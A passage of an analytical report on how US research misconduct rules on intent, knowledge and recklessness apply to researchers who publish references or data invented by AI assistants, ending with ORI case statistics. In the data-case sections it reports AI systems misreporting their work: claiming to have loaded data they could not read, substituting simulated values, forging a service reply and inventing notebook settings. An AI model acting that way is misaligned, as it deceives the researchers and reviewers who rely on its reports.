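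These two burdens overlap. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a researcher noticed that a camera had altered an image, the researcher has not proved honest error, but the institution has not proved knowledge either. Unless it can prove recklessness, it should not make a finding of misconduct. The researcher's burden matters most when a committee infers a state of mind from the circumstances, for example because the alteration is large and favours the hypothesis. The researcher must then produce evidence to rebut the inference. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) says that institutions must consider any evidence of honest error, whoever provides it.

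A committee has to rely on records of how the researcher obtained the data, because it cannot tell from the data alone whether they were invented. ORI warns against basing a finding only on AI-detection software, and experts may do no better. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones and were right 40 to 51 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

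### The data case in three versions

The paper that the researcher publishes in the data case could be identical, word for word, in each of the following versions.

| Version | What the researcher knew | Evidence that would help to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher asked for made-up numbers | The numbers were invented | A prompt that asks for values or for a particular result; a methods section that calls them measurements |
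| The researcher saw a warning and ignored it | The assistant could not read the file | The warning in the chat; a reply to it, or a later edit that removes it |
| The researcher had no sign that anything was wrong | Nothing beyond what the assistant reported | A chat in which the assistant reports success; the original file, dated before the chat |

In the first version, the researcher used the assistant to fabricate data. A prompt that asks for invented numbers is strong but not conclusive evidence of fraud, because researchers legitimately ask for test data while they wait for real measurements. Someone may ask for 200 artificial patients to try out a script and forget to replace them. To tell this from fraud, a committee would check the file history to see whether the script ever read a real dataset, what the researcher named the artificial one, and whether the label "simulated" was in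 an early draft and later disappeared.

The second version depends on where the warning appeared and what it said. A chat log can prove that the assistant displayed a message, but not that anyone read it. If the researcher replied "fine, carry on", there is little doubt that they did. If the only warning was a comment in the code, like the word "reconstruction" in the meta-analysis, a researcher who read just the final report might have missed it. A researcher who read "I used simulated values instead" would know that the numbers were false, so reporting them as measurements would be knowing fabrication. "Some rows could not be read" reveals only a risk, and the case would depend on whether the researcher was reckless.

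In the third version the log supports the researcher, but it could mislead a committee that relies on it, because Claude's report that it had loaded 2,400 rows would look like proof that the measurements existed. Other models that Yang and colleagues tested left similar false records. One had no access to an outside service that the task required, so it wrote an imitation of the service's reply, including a message number and usage statistics. Another filled gaps in a laboratory notebook with invented settings and attributed them to a comparison with the literature. The committee therefore has to compare the log with the original file and run the code again where it can.

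A genuine data file helps the researcher, who can analyse it properly and publish the correct result. It does not rule out that the researcher asked for invented data, since a person with disappointing measurements might ask for better ones. ORI suggests that committees look at whether most of the errors shifted the data towards the hypothesis. This is a sensible test of human mistakes, but it is weaker here because an assistant that knows the hypothesis from the conversation may produce numbers that support it without being asked.

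Repeating the conversation is not a reliable test either. The researcher may be telling the truth even if the assistant reports the problem honestly when the committee repeats the conversation. When the agents tested by Kaynar and colleagues were refused access to files, they were mostly honest but gave a confident wrong answer about one time in seven.

Much therefore depends on which records survive. Ankura says an institution may need to preserve prompts, outputs, uploaded files, model details and intermediate processing files, which may be scattered over personal devices, outside companies' systems and temporary chat histories. ORI does not specify which of these records researchers should keep, but the University of Arizona tells its researchers to keep copies of all their chat logs. Under the health rule, intentionally or knowingly destroying research records after learning of an allegation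 is itself evidence of misconduct. This does not cover a researcher who innocently deleted a chat months earlier, but that researcher may have lost the best evidence that the assistant gave no warning.

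## Intention and knowledge when a machine did the inventing

The same paper can come from a researcher who asked an AI assistant to make up numbers or from one who believed the made-up numbers were real. The US health rule distinguishes the two researchers by their state of mind, and its 2024 revision defined the terms for the first time. Acting intentionally means acting "with the aim of carrying out the act", and acting knowingly means acting "with awareness of the act". The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) repeats these definitions for the committees that apply them and allows a finding that someone acted both intentionally and knowingly.

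Neither definition specifies what counts as the act. An author who pastes a reference from a chatbot into a manuscript is aware of adding it but may not know that the cited work does not exist. Whether this is knowing fabrication depends on whether "the act" means adding the reference or reporting something false.

When the Department of Health and Human Services consulted the public on the revision, several people asked how the three states of mind differed. The department kept its proposed definitions of "intentionally" and "knowingly" to avoid adding terms that might themselves be ambiguous. It rewrote the definition of recklessness, which had referred to "acting" in general, and tied it to a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The other two definitions still refer only to "the act".

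### Which act the author must know about

If the act is putting the reference into the paper, almost every invented reference in print would have been included knowingly and intentionally, because the author meant to put it there. A committee would have to establish little more than who wrote the manuscript.

This reading would make other parts of the rule pointless. A scientist who misreads 1.7 as 7.1 and types 7.1 into a table also means to type it, so the state-of-mind requirement would do nothing, and only the exclusion of honest error would protect the scientist. The reading would also leave almost no room for a finding of recklessness. Under the guidance, a committee that finds someone reckless cannot also find that the person acted knowingly. People are nearly always aware of what they put in their own papers, so if that awareness were enough, nearly every case would be a knowing one.

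Suppose instead that the act is the fabrication. The author then acts knowingly only if aware that the material is made up. This fits the text better, since the rule requires that "the misconduct be committed" in one of the three states of mind, and typing a reference is not misconduct. It also fits the evidence that the Office of Research Integrity lists in support of intentional and knowing findings:

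- manipulation of figures or images;
- falsifications that all support one hypothesis;
- a motive, such as a wish to satisfy a referee;
- a number or pattern of falsifications that could not have arisen without intent and knowledge.

A committee needs a motive or a pattern to show that an author knew a figure was false, but not to show that the author knew it was in the paper.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar ambiguity in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009). A worker had given his employer false identity documents with numbers that happened to belong to real people. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" used another person's identification. The worker knew the documents were false, but the court held that the government also had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's. A criminal case does not bind a misconduct committee, but the same reasoning applies well to misconduct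 rules.

Under this reading, very few invented references count as knowing fabrication. Spector-Bagdady (2025), in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects AI tools to increase unintentional fabrication, which falls outside the definition of "knowingly". A committee would need evidence that the author noticed the reference was invented, such as a browser history with a search for the title that found nothing, or two drafts showing that the author deleted a dead link but kept the reference. ORI suggests comparing versions of a manuscript, along with emails and file metadata.

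Some of the evidence on ORI's list is weaker when an assistant wrote the references. In the urinary surgery article from the *Lancet* audit, 18 of the 30 references were invented. If a person had composed them, nobody would believe it was an accident, but a single request to a chatbot can produce 18 invented references as easily as one. If the author asked for studies that support a claim, all 18 will appear to support it. Motive is ambiguous too. An author who adds three references the night after a referee asks for more sources has a reason to add references, but not necessarily false ones.

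NIH and ORI staff suggested yet another meaning of "the act" in an NIH post of May 14, 2026. They warned that researchers who "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly use AI tools" in ways that deviate from accepted practice may cross into misconduct. On this reading, the researcher has to be aware of how they are using the tool. An author who knows that a journal bans AI-written text, and uses a chatbot anyway, knowingly breaks the journal's policy. But the author may not know that the text contains a false reference, and breaking the policy is not in itself fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. ORI's guidance to committees on state of mind, released two weeks later, doesn't repeat this wording, and under it a departure from accepted practice is not enough on its own to establish even recklessness.

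The author must also be aware of the fabrication at the time of reporting. Someone who learns from a reader's email after publication that a reference was invented did not report it knowingly. If they then copy the same reference list into a grant application, they report the invented reference again, this time knowingly.

### Whose act it is

In the background case, the assistant made up the references and the researcher reported them. On a strict reading, fabrication requires the same person to do both, so nobody committed it.

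The National Science Foundation has closed this gap by rewording its definition of misconduct. The definition that the NSF Office of Inspector General (2024) quoted in December 2024 did not mention tools. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* gives the revised text from the Foundation's guide to proposals and awards, which now covers misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of" another person, an organisation or a tool, and names AI-based tools as an example. The change applies to awards from December 8, 2025. A researcher therefore cannot blame a chatbot for making up a reference, just as someone who buys a manuscript from a paper mill cannot blame the mill for its data.

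The Foundation added wording about the assistance of tools to the definition of misconduct, but the federal policy makes state of mind a separate condition for a finding. Even if an author's use of two references invented by a tool fits that wording, the author may have pasted them in good faith, so a committee still has to ask what the author knew.

"Committed through" might imply a purpose, because we don't normally say that a person committed fraud through a machine that malfunctioned. The clause would then cover only researchers who used an assistant to fabricate, and it would add very little, since Resnik and Hosseini count a researcher who creates fake data with an AI tool as an uncontroversial case under the existing federal definition.

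The health rule has no such clause, but an administrative law judge reached much the same result without one. According to the Office of Research Integrity, the judge held a researcher named Sauer liable for reporting false images, regardless of who had created them. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a person called "Rune Dreser" had falsified them. The decision still depended on Sauer's state of mind, since the judge found that Sauer had reported the images intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

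### Instrument, assistant or colleague

People often compare AI assistants with more familiar sources of help. Each comparison brings its own assumptions about what the researcher knew.

When a laboratory balance has drifted by two grams and gives false weights, only the conduct of the scientist who reports them matters, and if the scientist had no reason to suspect the drift, the result is an honest error. This comparison works well for deciding whose act it is when an AI assistant invents a reference, but less well for deciding how far the researcher can rely on the output. A drifted balance still responds to what is on the pan, so the scientist can find the error and correct for it. An invented reference may have no connection to any publication, like a plausible weight that a balance shows when its pan is empty. A scientist who knows that the balance does this and never looks at the pan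 still doesn't know that a particular reading is false, but can hardly claim ordinary instrument error.

If a human research assistant invents interviews, the assistant is the fabricator and the committee considers the supervisor separately. With an AI assistant, the committee can consider only the supervisor, who may have known nothing. Comparing the AI to a human assistant becomes misleading if the committee also borrows rules from employment law. Employers are often liable for what employees do at work, and the law may treat what employees learn there as known to the employer. Under those rules, if an agent wrote "simulated values" in a code comment, the researcher would count as knowing about the comment even without opening the code. The health rule instead requires the committee to determine the respondent's own state of mind.

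Relying on a colleague is a closer comparison for the researcher's state of mind. A cardiologist who writes a paper with a statistician usually takes the statistics on trust and may be unable to check them, so the cardiologist wouldn't know if the statistician made them up. But *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a client alert on the 2024 revision, quotes a 2018 decision in which an administrative law judge said that an author could be liable merely for "recklessly" permitting false material in an article or proposal.

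There is also more reason to trust a colleague than a chatbot. The statistician has a reputation to lose and can face a misconduct finding. When Topaz and colleagues asked models for missing references without web search, even the model with the lowest rate of invention made up about a fifth of the references it gave. But an author who foolishly believed a chatbot did not know that its output was fabricated.

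### The responsibility gap

If the assistant cannot be guilty and the author did not know, it may seem that nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the classic argument for a conclusion of this kind. It concerns machines that learn, and has roughly four steps:

1. We can justly hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what they do.
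2. With ordinary machines, someone meets this condition. The operating instructions tell operators what the machine will do, so operators who follow them accept responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, its manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
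4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

Matthias illustrates the division of responsibility in step 2 with a candle. If you burn your house down while using one properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. His example of a learning machine is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, which leaves society with the gap.

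Step 3 does not quite describe a chatbot, because developers normally fix the model's parameters before release and a conversation does not change them. But the argument still applies, because it requires only unpredictability, and neither the developer nor the user can predict whether a particular answer will contain an invention.

The argument fails at step 4 for invented references. An elevator acts on the world by itself, whereas an invented reference does no harm to the research record until an author puts it in a paper. The author cannot control what the assistant writes but can control what the paper reports. In a footnote about software that identifies lung cancer cells, Matthias considers having an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. But the software is meant for places where no expert is available, and Matthias adds that nobody would need the machine if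 each one came with an expert. An assistant that finds references is still useful when someone checks them, because references are often much quicker to check than to find, and the researcher is there to check them.

This reply is weaker when checking takes as long as the work. Someone who uses an agent to extract figures from 400 trials saves no time if they reread all 400. But they can still check a sample, or tell readers that nobody checked the figures.

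Step 1 is vulnerable too. An operator may be unable to predict a machine's particular mistakes and still know that it makes mistakes. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites is to blame for leaving it in the hall, even though the owner cannot predict which visitor it will bite. A defender of Matthias can answer that the owner is to blame for taking a risk, not for choosing the victim. That answer seems right for misconduct cases, where it supports a charge of recklessness but not of knowledge.

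Some philosophers think the word "responsibility" covers too much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish culpability, or being to blame, from accountability, or having to explain oneself. They argue that the responsibility gap is a real problem that new technical or legal tools alone won't solve, and they propose designing systems for what they call meaningful human control. Research already has rules about accountability, so an author who is not to blame for an invented reference still has to explain it. The University of Arizona, for example, holds researchers ultimately responsible for their research, including any AI-generated content.

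In the background and review cases, then, intent is absent but there is no responsibility gap, just as when a scientist misreads a dial. A real gap would require an invention that a careful researcher could not have caught. This might happen if transcription software added a sentence to an interview and the researcher had already deleted the recording, as the ethics approval required. But blameless accidents also happen without learning machines. One of Matthias's examples is a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

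### The author who avoids finding out

An author may also avoid learning something on purpose, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Suppose that a co-author in the review case writes that several of the studies look odd, and the author replies that nobody should look them up until the journal has accepted the paper. The author doesn't know that any of the studies is invented, but has chosen not to find out.

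US courts often treat willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to support a finding that the company knew of the infringement. Under the Court's test, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

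Neither the health rule nor ORI's guidance on state of mind mentions wilful blindness. In the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained from it by fraud, Congress defined "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether information is true. A committee that reads deliberate ignorance into "awareness of the act" is adding a standard that the health department could have included in its rule but didn't.

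There is a good reason to include wilful blindness in the rule: if only actual awareness counts as knowledge, an author who suspects the references is better off not checking them. But the health rule already counts people as reckless if they know of a risk and are indifferent to it, and the author who told everyone not to look fits that description. Because recklessness is enough for misconduct, treating wilful blindness as knowledge will rarely change whether there is a finding of misconduct. It could affect the penalty, since the department can consider whether the conduct was knowing or reckless. The committee has to choose between the two, and recklessness is the safer finding because it does not depend on a doctrine missing from the rule.

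Most authors who fail to check are not wilfully blind. Take an author who asks GPT-5.5 for 20 references without web search. In the test by Mobini and colleagues, 6.8 percent of the model's references had no acceptable match at the high setting for reasoning effort. Any one reference is therefore very likely to be real. But if errors were independent of each other, the chance of at least one unmatched reference in the list would be

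1 − 0.932²⁰ ≈ 0.76.

Whether there is a "high probability" of an invented reference depends on whether the committee asks about one reference or the whole list. The author must also believe that the probability is high. In its July 2025 notice, which the University of Maine reproduces, NIH warned applicants that using AI might result in fabricated citations, but did not say how often.

The chat log may contain evidence that an author deliberately avoided learning the truth. For example, the author might have switched off web search after it failed to find a source, or told the assistant to stop marking doubtful references. A prompt that asks for "no caveats" is weaker evidence, because people often write this only to get clean text, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a demanding prompt can suppress a warning by accident.

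## Recklessness: indifference to a known risk

Most authors who publish an invented reference do so without intending to or noticing. A US institution can find misconduct against them only if it finds that they were reckless. Under the health rule, people act recklessly when they propose, perform or review research, or report its results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The rule has used the word since 2005 but did not define it until 2024.

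### What a committee has to show

The Office of Research Integrity, in its guidance on state of mind, divides the definition into three conditions. A finding of recklessness needs evidence of all three:

- the person was proposing, doing, reviewing or reporting research;
- the person was aware of a risk that material in it was fabricated, falsified or plagiarised;
- the person was indifferent to that risk.

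Anyone who submits a grant application or publishes a study meets the first condition for recklessness, so disputes over AI output will be about whether the person knew of the risk and was indifferent to it.

Under the guidance, a departure from accepted practice does not establish recklessness on its own. If everyone in a field looks up each reference before citing it, an author who doesn't has departed from practice, but may never have considered that a reference could be false. It is also not enough that the author should have taken more care, unless the author knew of a risk "under the particular circumstances". A committee therefore needs evidence of what the author knew about that piece of work, and evidence of what a sensible colleague would have done cannot replace it.

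Because of the word "unless", the sentence literally implies that a lack of care is enough for recklessness once a committee has proved knowledge. An author who knew that chatbots invent references, meant to look them up and forgot would then be reckless. But the guidance lists indifference as a separate condition, and people forget things they care about. It makes more sense to treat a lack of care as evidence of indifference, to be considered once the committee has shown that the author knew of the risk. The guidance is not binding, but the rule itself also requires indifference.

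### Why committees found the word difficult

Caron, Dohan and colleagues (2023), in *Defining "recklessness" in research misconduct proceedings*, describe how institutions handled recklessness before there was a definition. Three of them are lawyers at a firm that advises academic medical centers on misconduct cases. In their experience, the problem usually arises when the head of a laboratory has signed a paper containing someone else's fabricated data and says that they did not know and could not reasonably have found out. The committee must then decide whether poor supervision was reckless or merely negligent. Its members are usually scientists with no training in such distinctions, and they are reluctant to call a colleague guilty of misconduct for something the colleague failed to do.

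Earlier findings gave little guidance on recklessness. The government's case summaries typically stated that a respondent had acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" without specifying which. Of the 33 summaries on ORI's website in July 2023, only two rested on recklessness alone, and neither explained why. *More Than a Box to Check*, an article from the law firm Cohen Seglias, adds that until recent years institutions had relied entirely on findings of intent or knowledge.

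The fullest explanation of recklessness came from an administrative law judge who upheld findings against the researcher Christian Kreipke in 2018. Caron and colleagues identify two tests in the decision. Under the objective test, an author who includes material without validating it has failed to take proper care and is indifferent to the risk that it is false. The subjective test depends on the person, and Kreipke was reckless to assume that his laboratory's material was reliable because he knew that the laboratory was disorganised and kept poor records.

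The two tests would give different results in most cases of unchecked AI output. Under the objective test, an author who pastes in an unchecked reference is reckless even if they have never heard that chatbots invent references. The subjective test requires evidence of what the author knew about the chatbot.

Caron and colleagues proposed two questions for committees. Did the respondent include false, fabricated or plagiarised data without verifying it? Did the respondent take appropriate and sufficient action to protect the integrity of the data? They say that a committee must answer yes to both before it can find misconduct, but a yes to the second would clear the respondent, so they presumably mean no to that one. The 2024 definition requires that the respondent knew of a risk, which neither question covers.

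They also suggested what they called a more radical idea, a separate and lesser charge of grossly negligent failure to supervise or verify research. Committees could then act against a negligent supervisor without classing that person with someone who made up data. Caron and colleagues warned that a loosely worded charge could overwhelm institutions with complaints about poor supervision. The department did not adopt the charge.

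### The definition the department chose

The health department's draft definition (Federal Register, 2023) came from the Kreipke decision. To act recklessly was to act "without proper caution despite a known risk for harm". Commenters asked what "harm" meant, and several wanted examples that would separate careless supervision from reckless supervision.

The Department of Health and Human Services replaced "harm" with fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and said that the new wording would be easier to apply to research. It gave no examples and did not explain why it had changed "without proper caution" to "with indifference". For AI output, the change to "indifference" matters most. A person can work without proper caution out of haste, inexperience or misplaced trust, and a committee can see the lack of caution in the work itself, but it has to infer indifference because that is an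 attitude.

The new definition applies to allegations an institution receives from January 1, 2026, regardless of when the research took place. An author who used a chatbot in early 2023 and faces an allegation now will normally benefit from it. The committee would have to ask what the author knew then, when far fewer people had heard that chatbots invent references.

Other federal agencies use looser tests. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Assessing Intent in Research Misconduct Investigations* (2021), a person is reckless if they take a risk with materials without thinking or caring about the consequences, "even if the subject did not fully realize the risk". A chart in the document places recklessness under the standard of a reasonable person and knowledge under the standard of the individual. NASA's regulations refer to "reckless disregard of accepted practices", so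 they require disregard of a practice, not of a risk. Caron and colleagues doubted that NASA's wording would change the outcome of many cases. It could change the outcome of cases involving AI assistants, because an author may know that scholars should read what they cite but not know that a chatbot can make up a source.

The table applies each test to an author who published an unchecked reference from a chatbot without knowing that chatbots invent references. It assumes that the reference counts as data.

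| Test | What the committee must show | Is this author reckless? |
|---|---|---|
| Kreipke decision, objective test | The author included material without validating it | Yes |
| Kreipke decision, subjective test | The author knew of circumstances that made the material unreliable | No |
| Caron and colleagues | The author did not verify the material and took too few precautions | Probably |
| NSF Office of Inspector General | The author lacked proper caution or was indifferent, even without fully realizing the risk | Probably |
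| NASA | The author recklessly disregarded an accepted practice | Possibly, if the author knew the practice |
| Office of Research Integrity | The author knew of the risk and was indifferent to it | No |

A researcher with grants from both NIH and the National Science Foundation could therefore count as reckless under one agency's rules but not the other's, on the same facts.

### The argument that failing to check is reckless

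Resnik and Hosseini published their argument two months before ORI's guidance on state of mind. It has three steps:

1. AI assistants have a well-known tendency to invent references.
2. The researcher used an assistant and did not check its output.
3. The researcher was therefore indifferent to the risk of fabrication, and so was reckless.

They compare such a researcher to a reckless driver, who does not care about the danger to other people. They acknowledge that committees have rarely found misconduct on recklessness alone, and that recklessness is harder to prove than intent or knowledge. They also say that other agencies define recklessness similarly, but the inspector general's definition differs on whether the person must know of the risk. Their argument is much stronger under that definition.

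Step 1 is true of researchers as a group. The definition refers to "a known risk" without saying who must know it, so a committee could once have argued that common knowledge was enough, but the guidance requires that the respondent knew. Common knowledge is still good evidence. If nearly everyone in a department has heard of invented references, the respondent probably has too, and a committee needs only to find that more likely than not. In securities cases, many US courts go further and accept a danger "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it", as Caron and colleagues note, in place of proof that the person knew. Under the health rule, obviousness can only support an inference that the respondent knew, and the respondent can rebut it.

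Some people who should have known that AI assistants fabricate sources did not know it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz said he had not realized the program could do this. He had asked it whether one of the decisions was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm, largely because the lawyers stood by the decisions after the court had questioned whether they existed. The case was widely publicized, so the same excuse is less believable from anyone who wrote a paper later.

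### How specific the knowledge must be

If a committee proves that an author knew AI tools "make mistakes", it has proved that the author knew of a risk of error. The rule requires knowledge of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and a misspelled name or a wrong year is an error but not fabrication. An author who expected a chatbot to get some dates wrong has not necessarily foreseen that it would make up a whole article.

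At the other extreme, the rule could require the author to have known that the particular reference was risky. Almost no one would then be reckless, because people who paste in a reference in good faith do not know this. The most workable reading of "particular circumstances" lies between these extremes and requires the author to have known that this kind of tool, used in this way, sometimes invents this kind of material. The subjective test in Kreipke supports this reading, because Kreipke knew about the state of his own laboratory and did not need to know which image was false.

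Resnik and Hosseini cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on mental health topics in which about one reference in five was invented, with rates ranging from 6 to 46 percent depending on the disorder. A psychologist who had checked the tool's references on a well-studied disorder and found nearly all of them sound might honestly expect the same on an obscure one.

A researcher who knows that assistants invent references also may not know that they invent data. The researcher may have heard many stories about false citations and still assume that an assistant either reads a spreadsheet or reports that it cannot. Yang and colleagues found that assistants do sometimes invent data, but this is much less widely known. In a data case, a committee would therefore need evidence that the researcher knew assistants can invent numbers. The warning about an unreadable file, if the researcher saw it, would be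 the best evidence available.

### From not checking to not caring

Step 2 of Resnik and Hosseini's argument is usually easy to prove, because a search for the title would have exposed an invented reference. It is harder to prove when the author did check, but badly, for example by confirming only that the named researchers exist, work on the topic and publish in that journal.

Step 3 is the weakest, because indifference is only one possible reason for not checking references. Resnik and Hosseini recall that some early users regarded invented output as "just an annoyance". An author who thinks that way and submits a review article without looking up a single study fits the definition. So does one who tells a co-author that nobody reads reference lists. But an author may instead have planned to check the references on the last evening and run out of time, believed that a co-author had checked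 them, or asked the assistant to verify them and accepted its answer. In those cases the author left false references in print but was not clearly indifferent.

Accepting forgetfulness as an excuse would not make recklessness impossible to prove, though Resnik and Hosseini could object that anyone can claim to have forgotten. A committee can compare the excuse with the size of the omission. It is easy to believe that someone forgot to look up two references out of sixty, but much harder to believe that someone who knew of the risk forgot to open any of 100 studies while entering their results in a table. How the author behaved before and afterwards also matters. An author who corrected an earlier paper for the same fault, and then used the same method again, can hardly claim to have forgotten.

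Drafts can be evidence for or against recklessness. A note in the margin reading "check these refs, from ChatGPT" proves that the author knew of the risk and suggests that the author cared about it. If a later draft still contains the note and the author submitted the paper by accident with the references unchecked, the case looks like negligence. If the author deleted the note and changed nothing else, the committee has strong evidence of indifference.

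A driver who forgets to look in the mirror is careless but would not usually be called reckless, whereas one who sees thick fog and doesn't slow down is reckless, because they saw the danger and chose to ignore it. Resnik and Hosseini have shown that failing to check can be reckless and will often be good evidence of recklessness, but not that it is always reckless.

### What happens as the tools improve

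Resnik and Hosseini accept that invented references have become less common with some tools, but they think the problem is unlikely to disappear. The definition does not specify how large a known risk must be. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have based their criminal law, requires a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", but the health rule has no such wording. Every source carries some risk, since even a colleague's bibliography or a published database may contain a false entry. If any known risk were enough, an author who copied a reference from a respected textbook without looking it up could be found to have committed misconduct. Committees will therefore have to apply a threshold of their own, explicitly or not.

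Trusting an assistant becomes more reasonable as the risk of fabrication shrinks. An author whose assistant chooses references from a supplied list of real records, and almost never goes outside it, is in much the same position as someone using a library catalogue, although small error rates still add up over a long bibliography.

As AI assistants improve, new users are also less likely to discover that these tools can invent references. People who tried chatbots in 2023 often saw invented references, but a student who started with a much better assistant in 2026 may have used it for months without noticing one. A committee could no longer assume from heavy use of AI that the student had learned about the problem by experience, and might instead find that the student had come to trust the tool after long use.

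Lack of time is a believable reason for not looking up 100 studies when doing so takes an afternoon, but an author who knew of the risk has fewer explanations for not running software that can test the whole list in a few minutes. Resnik and Hosseini want publishers to invest in such software. If journals routinely screen submissions, however, some authors will honestly assume that the journal will catch anything false, and a committee would have to decide whether relying on the journal's check is indifference or misplaced trust.

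### Warnings, training and signatures

NIH's 2025 warning to grant applicants about fabricated citations also appeared in the Federal Register (2025). In May 2026, NIH staff advised researchers to check carefully that their references are accurate.

US law generally treats publication in the Federal Register as notice to everyone a document affects, so people cannot escape a legal requirement by saying they had not read it. But publication does not prove that a particular applicant actually knew of a risk. A committee that relied on the notice alone would be finding only that the applicant should have known, which is not enough for recklessness under the guidance.

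Evidence tied to the individual, such as a training record, an email the author answered, a referee's complaint about an earlier manuscript, or a signed statement, is stronger. What a warning said matters as much as how it was delivered. A course that shows trainees an invented reference and names the tools that produced it gives a committee much better evidence that the author knew about fabrication than a course that says only that AI "may be inaccurate," which proves awareness of error.

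Suppose a university asks every author to sign this before submission: "I know that AI tools can invent references, and I have looked up every reference they gave me." If an author signs without looking anything up, the signature is evidence that they knew the risk, and the false statement suggests they were indifferent to it. The author could still say, perhaps truthfully, that the sentence was one of thirty boxes on a form and that nobody reads them. A one-sentence statement about references that the author has to type or complete with a number would be harder to explain away.

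A university's policy on generative AI can also help establish recklessness, mainly as evidence that the researcher knew of the risk, provided that the university can show the researcher received the policy. ORI does not require universities to have such a policy, but says that one may assist committees in misconduct cases. Ankura cautions against presuming that a breach of an AI policy is research misconduct. The guidance on state of mind supports this, since a breach by itself proves only that the author did not follow the policy.

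Because recklessness requires knowing about the risk, a researcher who attends the training can be reckless, while one who never opened the invitation may be merely negligent. A researcher who skips the training for that reason has deliberately avoided learning the truth, but most people who skip it are just busy. Universities can reduce this unfairness by requiring the training before they give anyone access to an assistant, though this does not cover people who use their own accounts.

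### A student, a specialist and a user of search

Suppose three researchers each publish the review from the review case, in which 5 of the 100 studies do not exist. The studies count as data, and none of the researchers looked them up.

A doctoral student asked a free chatbot for relevant trials and added them to the tally. Being a student is no defence. The Report on Research Compliance (2022) describes a university that found a graduate student had committed "reckless acts of data falsification". Which committee hears the case may depend on the setting, since Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* send invented citations in coursework to the university's academic misconduct committee. If the review is federally funded health research, the outcome depends on what the student had learned about chatbots. A student who had completed a course on invented references,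 or had already found one in an earlier draft, knew of the risk, and entering 100 unread studies in a table looks like indifference to it. A student who had only a vague idea that chatbots are sometimes wrong was probably negligent.

The student's supervisor may be in a worse position. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* (2024), co-written by a former director of ORI, asks whether senior researchers who fail to train and oversee junior ones are indifferent to a known risk. It advises institutions to settle the duties of senior co-authors in their own policies. A supervisor who knows that chatbots invent references, knows that the student is using one, and signs the paper without asking how the student found the studies has ignored a specific risk, unlike a supervisor who had no reason to think the student was using a chatbot. Caron and colleagues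 suggest that committees examine how a supervisor oversaw daily work and whether the original data were readily available. In a literature review, the original data would be the articles, so a supervisor who had asked to see the folder of articles would have found five missing.

**An AI specialist** who has published on invented references cannot plausibly deny knowing about the risk, so the only question is whether they were indifferent to it. The specialist might answer that they had measured the assistant's error rate on similar requests, found it very low, and decided that a full check was not worth the time. Measuring the risk shows some attention to it, but accepting it on readers' behalf without telling them is close to what most people mean by not caring about the consequences. The answer would be much stronger if the paper had stated the measured error rate and said that nobody had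 opened every study, or if the specialist had checked a random sample. Without any of this, the specialist has the weakest defence of the three, because their expertise removes the excuse of ignorance and makes it harder to believe that they trusted the tool.

**A user of a search-connected tool** had heard that chatbots invent references and chose this tool to avoid the problem. Each study came with a link, and the tool reported that it had verified the list. This user knew of the general risk and took a step to reduce it, which is evidence against indifference. It is doubtful that the user knew of a risk in these circumstances. Rao and colleagues found that such systems can still give web addresses that have probably never existed, but few users will have read their paper.

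However, if the user clicked on one link, reached an error page and carried on, they knew of the risk from then on, and leaving the other 99 links unchecked would be hard to describe as trust. If the user clicked on none, a committee could argue that checking would have taken almost no effort and that only someone who did not care would have skipped it. The user could reply that people rarely test something they believe has already passed a test. On this evidence the reply is more convincing, because the user had picked the tool for its accuracy, and the committee would probably have to conclude that the user was careless rather than reckless.

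## What the Office of Research Integrity has found

The Office of Research Integrity publishes only a handful of misconduct findings a year, and few of them explain what counts as reckless. Two contested cases are more useful on that question. In each, an administrative law judge held a researcher responsible for false images without finding that the researcher had made them. An author who publishes an AI assistant's fabrications is in a similar position.

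### How many cases end in a finding

The Office of Research Integrity's (ORI) *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 177 closures, two of which were findings of research misconduct. According to Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026), ORI usually makes about ten findings a year and had not made so few since at least 2006. ORI's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

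| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Closed before any investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Institution found no misconduct and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| Institution found misconduct but ORI declined to pursue it | 43 | 82 |
| ORI made its own finding | 6 | 2 |
| Total closed | 119 | 177 |

Many of the cases that ORI closes in a year began in earlier years, so dividing findings by allegations would be misleading.

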